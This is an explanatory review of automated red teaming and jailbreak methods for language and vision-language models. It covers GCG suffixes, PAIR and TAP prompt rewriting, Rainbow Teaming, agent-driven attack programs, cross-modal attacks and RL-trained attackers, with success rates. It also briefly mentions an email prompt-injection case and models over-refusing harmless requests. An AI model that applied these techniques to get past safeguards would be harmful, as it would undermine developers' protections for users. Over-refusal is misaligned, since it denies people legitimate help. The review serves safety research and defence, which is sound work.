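# Automated red teaming of language models, and defending text and image inputs together

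## Red teaming, jailbreaks and models that read images

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with permission, to find failures that its makers can then fix. The term comes from security work. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) describes cybersecurity exercises in which a red team plays the attacker and a blue team defends its own machines. In security testing, the red team is the group of testers. AI developers now also use the term for attacks on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one small piece after another. The red team might try to make the model insult its user or leak private data. The system under attack is the target, and the judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack has worked. In automated red teaming, a program or a second model generates the attacks and revises them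 based on the results.

People use the term "red teaming" loosely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed industry cases and the research literature and found that significant questions remain about what AI red teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. They argued that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

Red teaming differs from running a benchmark, which is a fixed list of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the replies. Everyone runs the same list, so the results are easy to compare, but the list covers only the harms its compilers thought of. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's red team, says that red teaming takes far more human effort than benchmarking but can find new kinds of harm and fit the test to the place where a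 product will be used. Benchmarks are often built from the results of red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers found gaps in the safeguards of the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI then used the testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write more of the same kind, which produced an automatic test that it could run again on later versions.

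The comparison with ordinary software testing is less exact. A software flaw is usually a particular mistake, which a tester can reproduce and a programmer can correct. Bullwinkel's team found one in an AI product, a video service that ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-processing component. A specially made file could use the flaw to reach the service's internal resources, so the service updated the component and isolated it from the network. Harmful answers from a language model are seldom so easy to fix. The same prompt may fail on one try and work on the next, nobody can point to the line of code responsible, and people disagree about whether the answer was harmful. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, add that many well-known AI flaws have no known fix, though they note that this is also true of some ordinary security flaws, such as Spectre,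 a class of flaws in modern processors. They still want AI red teaming to join the older discipline, because real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or a database. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that current practice focuses too much on the model and too little on the application around it. This is a fair caution about most of the numbers in the field, since an attack that works on a bare model may fail against a product that adds filters.

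### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who plants an instruction in material the model will read, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's e-mail. A scammer targets the user by sending a message with a hidden instruction to show a malicious link, and the assistant may obey it when it reads the message.

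Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. His definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere. Strictly, this also covers a user who types hostile text into the application. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "indirect" prompt injection for attacks whose hostile text is planted in outside content. Models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive all text as one stream. Willison (2026) summarises research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which found that models could not reliably tell their own privileged text from untrusted input.

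A defence that made a model refuse every harmful request might still let it forward a user's mail to a stranger, because forwarding mail is not a harmful request.

### Refusals, guard models and access to the weights

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model has little tendency to refuse requests, so developers train it further to refuse dangerous ones. The simpler method, fine-tuning, continues the training on a small set of chosen examples in which a dangerous request is met with a refusal. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey of attacks and defences by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), describes work that used only a few hundred such examples. In the more elaborate method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a "preference model" learns to predict which reply they would choose, and further training pushes the language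 model towards replies that the preference model scores highly. Neither method guarantees a refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that a long enough prompt can draw out any output a model has some chance of producing, so training makes jailbreaks harder but does not eliminate them. Trained models may also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that declines to explain how to "kill" a Python process, a routine operation on a computer.

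A guard model is a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not. It can check the user's input before the target model receives it, or the target's reply before the user sees it, without changing the target's training. Chen and colleagues mention a scheme that deletes a prompt piece by piece, runs a safety filter on what remains after each deletion, and flags the whole prompt if any remainder looks harmful. This is meant to catch harmful requests padded with distracting text. Lowering a guard model's threshold for flagging text catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests.

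How far an attacker gets against these defences depends partly on their access to the model. Someone with only a chat window can send an input, read the reply and try again, which Lin and colleagues call black-box access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. They can use the weights to compute the gradient of the probability that the target gives a chosen answer, which shows how to change each part of the input to raise that probability fastest. They can then repeat small changes until the answer becomes likely. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and avoid any guard model by running the target on their own machine. Sinha and colleagues point out that a developer who has released a model's weights cannot repair the copies already in circulation.

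In practice the gap is narrower than it sounds. Purpura and colleagues report that some attack texts computed on open models have also worked on closed ones, although such texts look like gibberish and a filter for improbable text commonly catches them. Microsoft's testers found that simple techniques often matched gradient methods and sometimes beat them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model states these along with the attacker's resources, and a claim that a system withstood attacks means very little without one.

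### How a model reads a picture

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A common design adds two parts in front of a language model.

The picture first goes through the image encoder, a neural network that divides it into small squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that captures what the square shows and how it relates to the rest of the picture. With squares of 14 by 14 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. Developers often take the encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions to place both in a shared vector space, so that a photograph of a dog is near the words "a photograph of a dog".

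The language model cannot use these vectors as they are. It has its own vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word, and they generally differ from the encoder's in length and always in meaning. A connecting layer translates. In its simplest form it is a single matrix *W*, learned in training, which turns each image vector *v* into

*h* = *Wv*,

a vector of the length that the language model expects. The language model then receives one long sequence, *h*₁, …, *h*₂₅₆, *e*₁, …, *e*ₘ, in which the *h*'s come from the picture and the *e*'s from the *m* words and fragments of the user's question. It processes them together and writes its answer piece by piece, just as it would after a text.

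An image reaches the language model without first being converted to text. A filter that reads only the typed text therefore misses it, and refusals learned from text may not carry over to images. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested one model that usually refused illegal requests typed in the text box but often complied when the same kind of request was written on the image. An attack that works through the image, or through image and text together, is called a cross-modal attack.

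### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack, or of a defence, is the attack success rate. In its plain form it is

attack success rate = number of successful attacks ÷ number of attempted attacks.

If a red team sends 200 attack prompts and the judge counts 30 of the replies as successes, the attack success rate is 15 per cent. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a success. Lin and colleagues note that some studies look for stock refusals such as "I am sorry" while others ask a language model to decide, and studies also differ in whether they count single attempts or whole attack goals.

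### Two experiments of 2022

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe a large manual exercise at the AI company Anthropic. They hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk an AI assistant into behaving badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies doubled the chances of catching a failure, and the workers' choices supplied the comparisons for a preference model. After each attack, the worker rated its success from 0 to 4. The assistant ran on models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, in four versions: a plain model, one prompted with examples of good conduct, one that drafted 16 replies and kept the least harmful, and one trained with RLHF.

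The preference model's scores showed the RLHF models becoming harder to attack as they grew, and no trend with size for the other versions. But RLHF had trained those models to score well on that same preference model, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. The version that picked from 16 drafts resisted attacks best, though largely by being evasive. The prompt with examples of good conduct had looked effective in earlier tests on fixed inputs but made no discernible difference against people trying to attack the model, so a benchmark could not have replaced the exercise.

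In the same exercise, about 50 of the workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks, and a few, who were paid by the task, reused a template, changing one word each time. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, they and the original attackers agreed poorly on which attacks had succeeded. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.32, rising to 0.49 for a plain yes or no. Ganguli and colleagues called manual red teaming expensive and possibly slow at scale.

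Earlier that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had used a language model instead of people to write attacks. This attacker model was Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and the target was a chatbot built on the same model. They gave the attacker the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, and it generated continuations until it had produced half a million different questions. The chatbot answered them, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the replies, an attack success rate of 3.7 per cent.

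Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each question that drew an offensive reply and penalising it for drifting too far from its starting point. With the penalty at its weakest, the success rate passed 40 per cent, more than ten times the earlier rate. But 78 per cent of the questions now contained the word "invisible", mostly in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, so the higher rate came largely from finding one weakness repeatedly. In a comparable set of questions written by paid human adversaries, 36 per cent were themselves offensive, against 2.3 per cent of the questions the attacker model wrote before this training. Perez and colleagues took this to suggest that the two approaches catch different failures. They also warned that a biased or inaccurate classifier raises false alarms and, worse, misses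 whole kinds of failure.

Many later systems run in a loop. In the one Purpura and colleagues describe, the attacker model writes an attack, the target answers, a judge scores the exchange, and the attacker model uses the score to rewrite the attack for another round.

### The agenda of 2026

In a January 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues list automated red teaming, cross-modal collaborative defence and standardised evaluation among the directions for future research. They call for automated attack methods, for instance ones based on reinforcement learning, that exploit the relation between image and text to expose weaknesses a text-only search would miss. They also call for comprehensive benchmarks, naming JailBreakV-28K, a collection of 28,000 test cases for models that take images. To measure how well a model remains robust over time, they propose tests that simulate multi-turn conversations.

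The survey proposes that the visual and textual inputs should verify each other's legitimacy as a defence. This could help when a request is harmful only in combination with an image. "How do I open this?" is harmless beside a picture of a jam jar but could be a request for help with a break-in beside a picture of a neighbour's front door, and a filter that saw only the sentence or only the photograph would not flag it. But the survey covers the idea in a single sentence, and does not specify which component should do the verifying or what should happen when the picture and text are each unobjectionable but harmful together.

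## Generating attacks by search

The loop that Purpura and colleagues describe, of attack, answer, score and revision, fits into a few lines of pseudocode. The search starts from a goal, such as getting the target to give a reply that its developer forbade, and the generator is whatever carries out the "propose" step:

```
history = empty
repeat at most K times:
    candidate = propose(goal, history)
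    answer    = target(candidate)
    score     = judge(goal, candidate, answer)
    if score >= threshold: return candidate
    add (candidate, answer, score) to history
return "no attack found"
```

Suppose a developer tells a chatbot never to say the word "green", and the goal is to make it do so. The judge gives 10 if the word appears, 0 for a flat refusal, and something in between if the answer comes close. In round one the generator asks what colour grass is, and the chatbot says it can't discuss that, which scores 0. In round two the generator asks what yellow and blue paint make. The chatbot answers "the colour of leaves", which scores 6. It seems the chatbot will discuss the colour if it doesn't have to name it, so in round three the generator asks for the English translation of the French word *vert*. The chatbot says "green" and the search stops. A judge that only answered yes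 or no would have given the first two rounds the same score, leaving the generator with only the wording of the replies to guide its next question.

Methods differ mainly in what they change from one round to the next, which also determines how much access to the target they need.

### Changing tokens by gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched over tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request alone and adds a string of tokens after it, called a suffix. During the search the score is the probability that the target opens its reply by agreeing, with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. If *x* is the request with its suffix and *y*₁, …, *y*ₕ are the tokens of that opening, GCG looks for the suffix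 that minimises

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₕ | *x*).

The idea is that once a model has begun to comply, it will probably continue. The opening of the reply has to restate the request because a suffix could otherwise succeed by changing the subject to something harmless that the target would also answer with "sure".

A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 640,000 single-token replacements, too many to test at every step. GCG therefore uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would lower *L*, and shortlists the most promising at each position. It draws a random batch from the shortlists, runs the target on each candidate to get the exact value of *L*, keeps the best, and repeats the process. To find one suffix that works for many requests, it adds up the losses over several requests and models.

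GCG made Vicuna, an open model, produce the exact target string in 88 of 100 cases. AutoPrompt, a very similar earlier method that picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, succeeded in 25. Suffixes computed on open models also worked against closed ones, with success rates of up to 84 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1 per cent for Claude. Zou and colleagues thought the high GPT figure might reflect Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs. The test of success was also lenient, since any reply without a stock refusal counted as a success, according to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023).

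GCG needs the weights of at least one model similar to the target, and it does not search for tactics. In the colour game, it would look for a meaningless string that made "green" a likely first word, so the developer would not learn that translation was a way around the rule.

### Rewriting a prompt in a line or a tree

An attacker model can revise prompts in ordinary language with only chat access to the target. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which follows the pseudocode above almost line by line. The attacker model gets the goal and one of three sets of standing instructions, which steer it towards logical argument, appeals to authority or role-play. With each new prompt, it also writes a short assessment of the search so far. It sees the whole history, while the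 target receives each prompt in a new conversation. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these searches in parallel, each for at most three rounds, so each goal required at most 90 queries.

PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 goals against Vicuna, at an average of 10 queries per success, and on 48 against GPT-4. GCG, which Chao and colleagues ran for 500 steps of 512 trials each, needed about 256,000 queries per goal and succeeded on 56 against Vicuna. Neither method was very effective against the most cautious models of the time. PAIR succeeded on 4 goals against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Of the prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27 per cent of PAIR's also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4 per cent of GCG's. The GCG figure is far below the one Zou and colleagues reported, perhaps because Chao and colleagues optimised each suffix for one request on one model, used a stricter judge, and tested a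 later version of GPT-4.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's line of revisions into a tree. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes several variations of each surviving prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search. If ten prompts survive a round and each yields four variations, the next round starts with 40 candidates and again keeps at most ten. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation and no pruning.

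TAP reached a 90 per cent success rate against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while the best earlier method reached 60 per cent with 37.7. Mehrotra and colleagues then removed branching and pruning one at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84 to 48 per cent. Without pruning, it stayed within 12 points of the full method's rate, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

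Both methods stop at the first success. A developer who wanted to know all the ways of getting the chatbot to say "green" would learn only one, and would have to supply a new goal to test any other word.

### Keeping the best attack of every kind

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) objected to PAIR and TAP because the human effort of writing goals grows with the number of attacks wanted. They also pointed out that searches which reward only success tend to lose variety. Their method keeps an archive arranged as a grid, with ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

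In each round, the program picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A mutator model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new category and then to fit the new style. If the result is too similar to its parent, the program drops it. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge model compares the answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The cell keeps whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer. In the colour game, the rows could be forbidden colours and the columns tactics such as translation or paint mixing. A prompt that succeeded in getting "green" by translation would then give the search a starting point for getting "red" by translation.

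The method adapts an older algorithm called MAP-Elites, which *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor to Rainbow Teaming, sets out in pseudocode. There, a new solution *x*′ with features *z*′ takes over the cell *z*′ if the cell is empty or if

*f*(*x*′) > *F*[*z*′],

where *f* is a numerical score and *F*[*z*′] is the score of the current occupant. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the numbers with head-to-head comparisons because a prompt with the maximum score can never lose its cell, even to a better one.

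After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the stored prompts worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98 per cent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Rainbow Teaming did worse when it ignored the archive while writing new prompts, and also when it rewrote prompts only within their own cells. This supports the idea that an attack of one kind helps to find attacks of another. The 92 per cent is not comparable with PAIR's or TAP's figures, because Rainbow Teaming chooses its own request within each category and can settle on one that the target handles badly, whereas PAIR is given its goal. People also draw up the grid, so the archive does not cover any category of risk that they left out.

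Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, searched a much larger space without a grid. They took 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that an earlier project, WildTeaming, had collected from the internet. Pairing one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion combinations. WildTeaming picked combinations at random and had an attacker model write a prompt from each. The new method draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network predicts a mean reward *μ* and an uncertainty *σ* for each. The method then samples a score for each combination from the normal distribution *N*(*μ*, *σ*²) and passes the highest-scoring one to the attacker model. The judge's verdict updates the network. An unfamiliar combination has a large *σ*, so it sometimes scores high, which keeps the search from settling too early on combinations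 that already work.

A single setting controls the size of *σ* and therefore the balance between variety and success. Across 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, random selection succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time. A network set to explore widely reached 15.5 per cent, with attacks about as varied as the random ones. A network set to exploit what it had learned reached 45.0 per cent, but its successful attacks were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.35 compared with 0.26.

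Zymet and colleagues also tested their method on HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. It succeeded on 93.4 per cent of requests against Llama-3-70B, with up to 150 attempts per request. They quote an earlier paper's figures of 67.2 per cent for AutoDAN-Turbo, which stores tactics that have worked for later use, 24.4 per cent for both TAP and Rainbow Teaming, and 21.5 per cent for PAIR. They did not rerun those methods, and they tested only three open models. More fundamentally, their method can only recombine tactics that someone has already written down.

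### Editing the attack program

In all of these methods people wrote the search procedure and the program carried it out. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, handed the procedure itself to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. The agent edits one file, which determines how to build prompts, which techniques to combine and which target gets which attack. A separate program that the agent may not change runs the file for five minutes, has three judge models vote on each answer, and computes

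*S* = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + categories + targets).

Success is the share of attempts that at least two judges count as successful. Diversity measures how much the prompts differ from each other, and novelty is the share of prompts unlike those of the previous three rounds. The last two terms are the share of harm categories with at least three successes and the share of targets with at least one. The agent keeps its edit if *S* rises and otherwise restores the old file. It also receives the results for each technique and target, and keeps notes on what it has tried.

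Gautam and colleagues tested whether this freedom matters by running three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each. An agent that could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique, averaged a 46 per cent success rate in the later rounds. One that could also add new techniques as text templates averaged 64 per cent, and one that could rewrite anything in the file averaged 79 per cent. They tested only one target and say the comparison needs repeating on stronger ones.

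For their main result they let the agent work against four models for 36 rounds, kept the 200 best prompts, and sent these to five models that had played no part in the search. The prompts succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time on average, 17.0 points more than JBDistill-Bench, the strongest of eight existing prompt sets. The success rates, in per cent, vary a great deal between models:

| Held-out model | AutoRISE | JBDistill-Bench |
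|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0 | 37.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| Grok 4 | 21.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 40.0 | 23.0 |

Three-fifths of the gain comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to GPT-4.1, a model the agent attacked during the search. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the average lead would be 8.5 points. Gautam and colleagues also sent the older published prompts without adapting them to any target. The result therefore shows that the new prompts beat the older ones, but not that AutoRISE would beat PAIR or TAP running live against the same model. A second run of 150 rounds targeted two better-defended models, and its prompts succeeded 12.2 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 26.8 per cent against o4-mini. The two runs together cost $116.

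Coding agents have also revived the older methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that started from a library of more than 30 GCG-style algorithms and rewrote them. Against an open guard model from OpenAI, the best existing algorithm succeeded on 47.5 per cent of 40 unseen requests and the best new one on 80 per cent. Most of the progress came from recombining existing algorithms and tuning their settings, and rarely from new ideas. When the same agent started from GCG alone, its best loss on a simpler test task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library, even though it could search the internet.

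In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) did something similar for attacks that need no access to the weights. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs, and an agent revised each one, combined pairs and invented new ones. Against four recent models, the original 47 methods succeeded 18.8 per cent of the time on average, and the revised versions 47.3 per cent. The success rate of one method that replaces words with emoji rose from 0.5 to 60.5 per cent after the agent had a helper model devise a new encoding for each request. So the low scores of old methods on current models partly reflect outdated details, and a defence that recognises only the published version of an attack may soon stop working.

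An attack's success rate on the models used in the search did not reliably predict its success rate on other models. One of RedDarwin's invented attacks averaged 96.5 per cent on the four development models but 12 per cent on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the agent had never attacked. A revised version of another method did better on Gemini than on the development models. Ma and colleagues therefore kept many attacks and let an agent choose among them using the target's replies. In a test of 50 requests, with ten queries per request, this approach had a success rate of 100 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 92 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5. A single judge model scored the results, and the researchers checked a sample of its scores against human judgements.

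These agents depend heavily on the attacks they start with. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a written guide to attack tools and revises it from experience. The paper reports that this agent's performance, too, depends on how strong and varied the tools are. Such an agent could easily miss a weakness that no published attack comes close to exploiting.

### Searching over text and picture together

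With a vision-language model as the target, the generator has two things to revise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IDEATOR*, used one vision-language model to attack another. In each round the attacker model reads the target's last reply and looks at the last picture. It then writes an analysis *a* of what went wrong, a new text prompt *t*, and a description *d* of a new picture. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, draws the picture, and the target receives it together with the text. If *A* is the attacker model, *G* the image generator and *V* the target, round *n* runs

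(*a*ₙ, *t*ₙ, *d*ₙ) = *A*(*I*ₙ₋₁, *R*ₙ₋₁),  *I*ₙ = *G*(*d*ₙ),  *R*ₙ = *V*(*I*ₙ, *t*ₙ),

where *I* is the picture and *R* the reply. In the first round the attacker model has only the goal. To get the chatbot to say "green", it might describe a meadow under a clear sky and ask for the colour of the lower half of the picture.

Wang and colleagues tested IDEATOR by running seven separate searches of three rounds for each of 100 harmful goals, with MiniGPT-4 as both attacker and target. They reviewed the replies by hand and counted only harmful content that was relevant and actionable. IDEATOR succeeded on 94 per cent of the goals, with a mean of 5.34 queries per success. This equalled the best white-box method in their comparison, though MiniGPT-4 was an easy target that complied with 35 per cent of the goals without any attack. More impressively, the same pairs of text and image often worked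 on other models. They succeeded 82 per cent of the time on LLaVA, compared with 7 per cent for the plain requests; 88 per cent on InstructBLIP, compared with 12 per cent; and 75 per cent on Chameleon, compared with 16 per cent. Wang and colleagues later used the method to build a benchmark.

Revising attacks had no clear advantage over starting afresh. A single search of three rounds succeeded on 68 per cent of the 100 goals, and three fresh starts without revision succeeded on 64 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven fresh starts reached 85 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for three searches of three rounds each, which use up to nine queries. Much of the method's strength seems to come from trying several different ideas. Chao and colleagues had also found that PAIR worked well with many short searches.

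The pictures also added less than the design suggests. When Wang and colleagues used only the text from each pair, the success rate was 86 per cent, and with only the picture it was 85. Text alone did worse on crime, probably because the underlying language model had learned to refuse such requests, and pictures alone did worse on hate speech and self-harm. Combining the two gained eight points over text alone, so most of the goals did not require both. IDEATOR's loop does not reward attacks that need both over attacks that would work without the picture. IDEATOR also needs an attacker model that is capable but still willing to write attacks, and Wang and colleagues name this trade-off between capability and willingness as its main limitation.

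## Training a model to attack other models

PAIR, TAP and IDEATOR do not change the attacker model's weights, so nothing from one search carries over to the next. Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The attacker reads a prompt *z*, which may state a goal or give a few examples, and writes an attack *x*. The target replies with *y*, and a judge gives the reply a numerical reward, *R*(*y*). The training program then adjusts the attacker's weights to make attacks with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and repeats this process many thousands of times. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker this way, and it ended up mostly repeating itself.

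### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) attributes this repetition to the reward. Suppose that in the colour game, translation gets the chatbot to say "green" 90 per cent of the time and paint mixing 80 per cent. An attacker that alternates between the two succeeds 85 per cent of the time, so training for success drives it towards translation alone. Even if both tricks worked equally well, training would not push an attacker that had found translation to look for paint mixing.

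The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. Write *π* for the attacker's probabilities of producing each text, and *π*₀ for the same probabilities before training. The training then maximises the average of

*R*(*y*) − *β* *D*(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *π* has moved from *π*₀. The ideal attacker under this rule writes each attack *x* with a probability proportional to *π*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*), where *r*(*x*) is the average reward for *x*. If *β* is small, nearly all the probability goes to the few best attacks. If *β* is large, the attacker hardly changes, and an untrained model writes varied prompts that seldom work. Hong and colleagues tried several values of *β*, and none gave both variety and success.

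They therefore added terms to the reward, which in its full form became

*R*(*y*) + *G*(*x*) − *β* *D*(*π* ‖ *π*₀) − *λ*₀ log *π*(*x* | *z*) + *λ*₁*B*₁(*x*) + *λ*₂*B*₂(*x*).

*G* penalises unnatural text. A separate classifier estimates the probability that *x* is gibberish, and *G* is minus that probability. The logarithm term, called an entropy bonus, is larger for text that the attacker was unlikely to write, which discourages it from settling on one wording. But an attacker could still get that bonus by choosing at random among a few old attacks. The novelty terms *B*₁ and *B*₂ prevent this by comparing *x* with attacks from earlier in training, so the reward for an attack falls each time the attacker repeats it. *B*₁ is minus the overlap in short word sequences. *B*₂ is minus the similarity in meaning, which a model estimates by turning each text into a vector and comparing the vectors'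 directions.

Hong and colleagues set *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to 1. Leaving the other terms aside, suppose that a success is worth 1 and both similarities run from 0 to 1. A tenth translation trick that succeeds, with similarities of 0.9, earns 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. An untried idea that fails, with similarities of 0.2, earns 0 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, so the attacker earns more by trying something new. If the novelty weights were too high, the attacker could favor novelty at the expense of success, and Hong and colleagues list the need to tune these weights as a limitation.

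The attacker was a small GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. With the novelty terms, it drew at least as many toxic replies from its first three targets as an attacker trained without them did, and its prompts were more varied. The entropy bonus alone helped only slightly. The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from a chat version of Llama 2, whose developers had reported no toxic replies on a standard set of prompts.

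The published examples from Llama 2 are less alarming than that number. In one, the model told the user that becoming a doctor was not realistic "as you are a language model". A toxicity classifier gave this reply a 94 per cent probability of being toxic. In another, the model denied that college football was a real activity. These replies are silly but hardly toxic, and the attacker seems to have learned partly to find the classifier's mistakes. In a pilot study, 16 people spent five minutes each trying to provoke the same model, and none drew a reply that the classifier rated above 50 per cent. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that automated red teaming is powerful. It may also mean that people trying to provoke real toxicity do not happen to trigger the classifier's errors.

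*DiveR-CT* (2024), a later method of the same kind, reports that novelty rewards based on the meaning of past attacks encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

OpenAI also made attacks more varied by giving the attacker many different goals. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how GPT-4T generated examples of forbidden advice, and how a separate attacker model then learned to elicit each one. In the technical paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the attacker's prompt contains an instruction and an example attack. A harmless example of an instruction is to write an attack that makes an AI persuade its user to exercise daily. Each goal also has its own criteria for success, which become a rule-based reward. OpenAI combined this reward with a moderation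 model's verdict and a bonus for differing from past attempts. If the goal were to get the chatbot to say "red", the rule-based reward would be zero for another "green", even if translation reliably produced it.

### Goals that the training left out

Most attacker models have been trained with a content-safety classifier as the judge. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) point out that these classifiers have seen few examples of content such as malware or stolen data. An attacker trained against one might learn to provoke only profanity, because that is enough to earn the reward. The researchers wanted an attacker that could take any goal stated in plain words, including goals for which no good judge existed during training.

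In this method, a large model, Qwen3-235B, reads the goal and writes specific examples of it, ways to disguise a request, and a rubric, which is a list of points for judging the target's reply. The examples and disguises go into the prompts for a much smaller attacker, Qwen3-8B. A judge model applies the rubric, and the attacker receives one of three rewards: low if its output contains no readable attack, slightly higher if the attack fails, and high if it succeeds.

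Padmakumar and colleagues took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and held some of them out of training. They used garak's own detectors to judge whether attacks on the held-out goals had worked. The attackers had never trained against these detectors, so they could not have learned to exploit the detectors' mistakes. The trained attackers still did better than the untrained Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that some of the skill carries over to new goals, though the attackers also had examples and disguises that the large model had written for those goals. The comparison does not show whether the trained attackers would beat a search method such as TAP.

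### Training both sides at once

An attacker trained against a fixed target can learn to exploit only that target's weaknesses, and a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn to recognise only those attacks. In self-play, the attacker and defender train at the same time, so each has to adapt as the other improves.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) trains a single model as both attacker and defender. As attacker, the model rewrites a request, either disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten request. A guard model, WildGuard, then labels the exchange. The defender earns a reward if its answer is harmless, and also if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. The attacker earns a reward in the opposite cases. Without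 the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

The core of this is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses:

min over *π*ₐ, max over *π*_d, of the average of *r*(*x*, *y*).

Here *π*ₐ and *π*_d are the strategies of the attacker and the defender, and *r* is the score of the answer *y* to the prompt *x*. The score is negative for an unsafe answer, zero for a bare refusal, and positive for a safe and helpful answer. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve by changing its own. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If any prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could lower that average below zero by sending only that prompt, so the strategies would not be at equilibrium.

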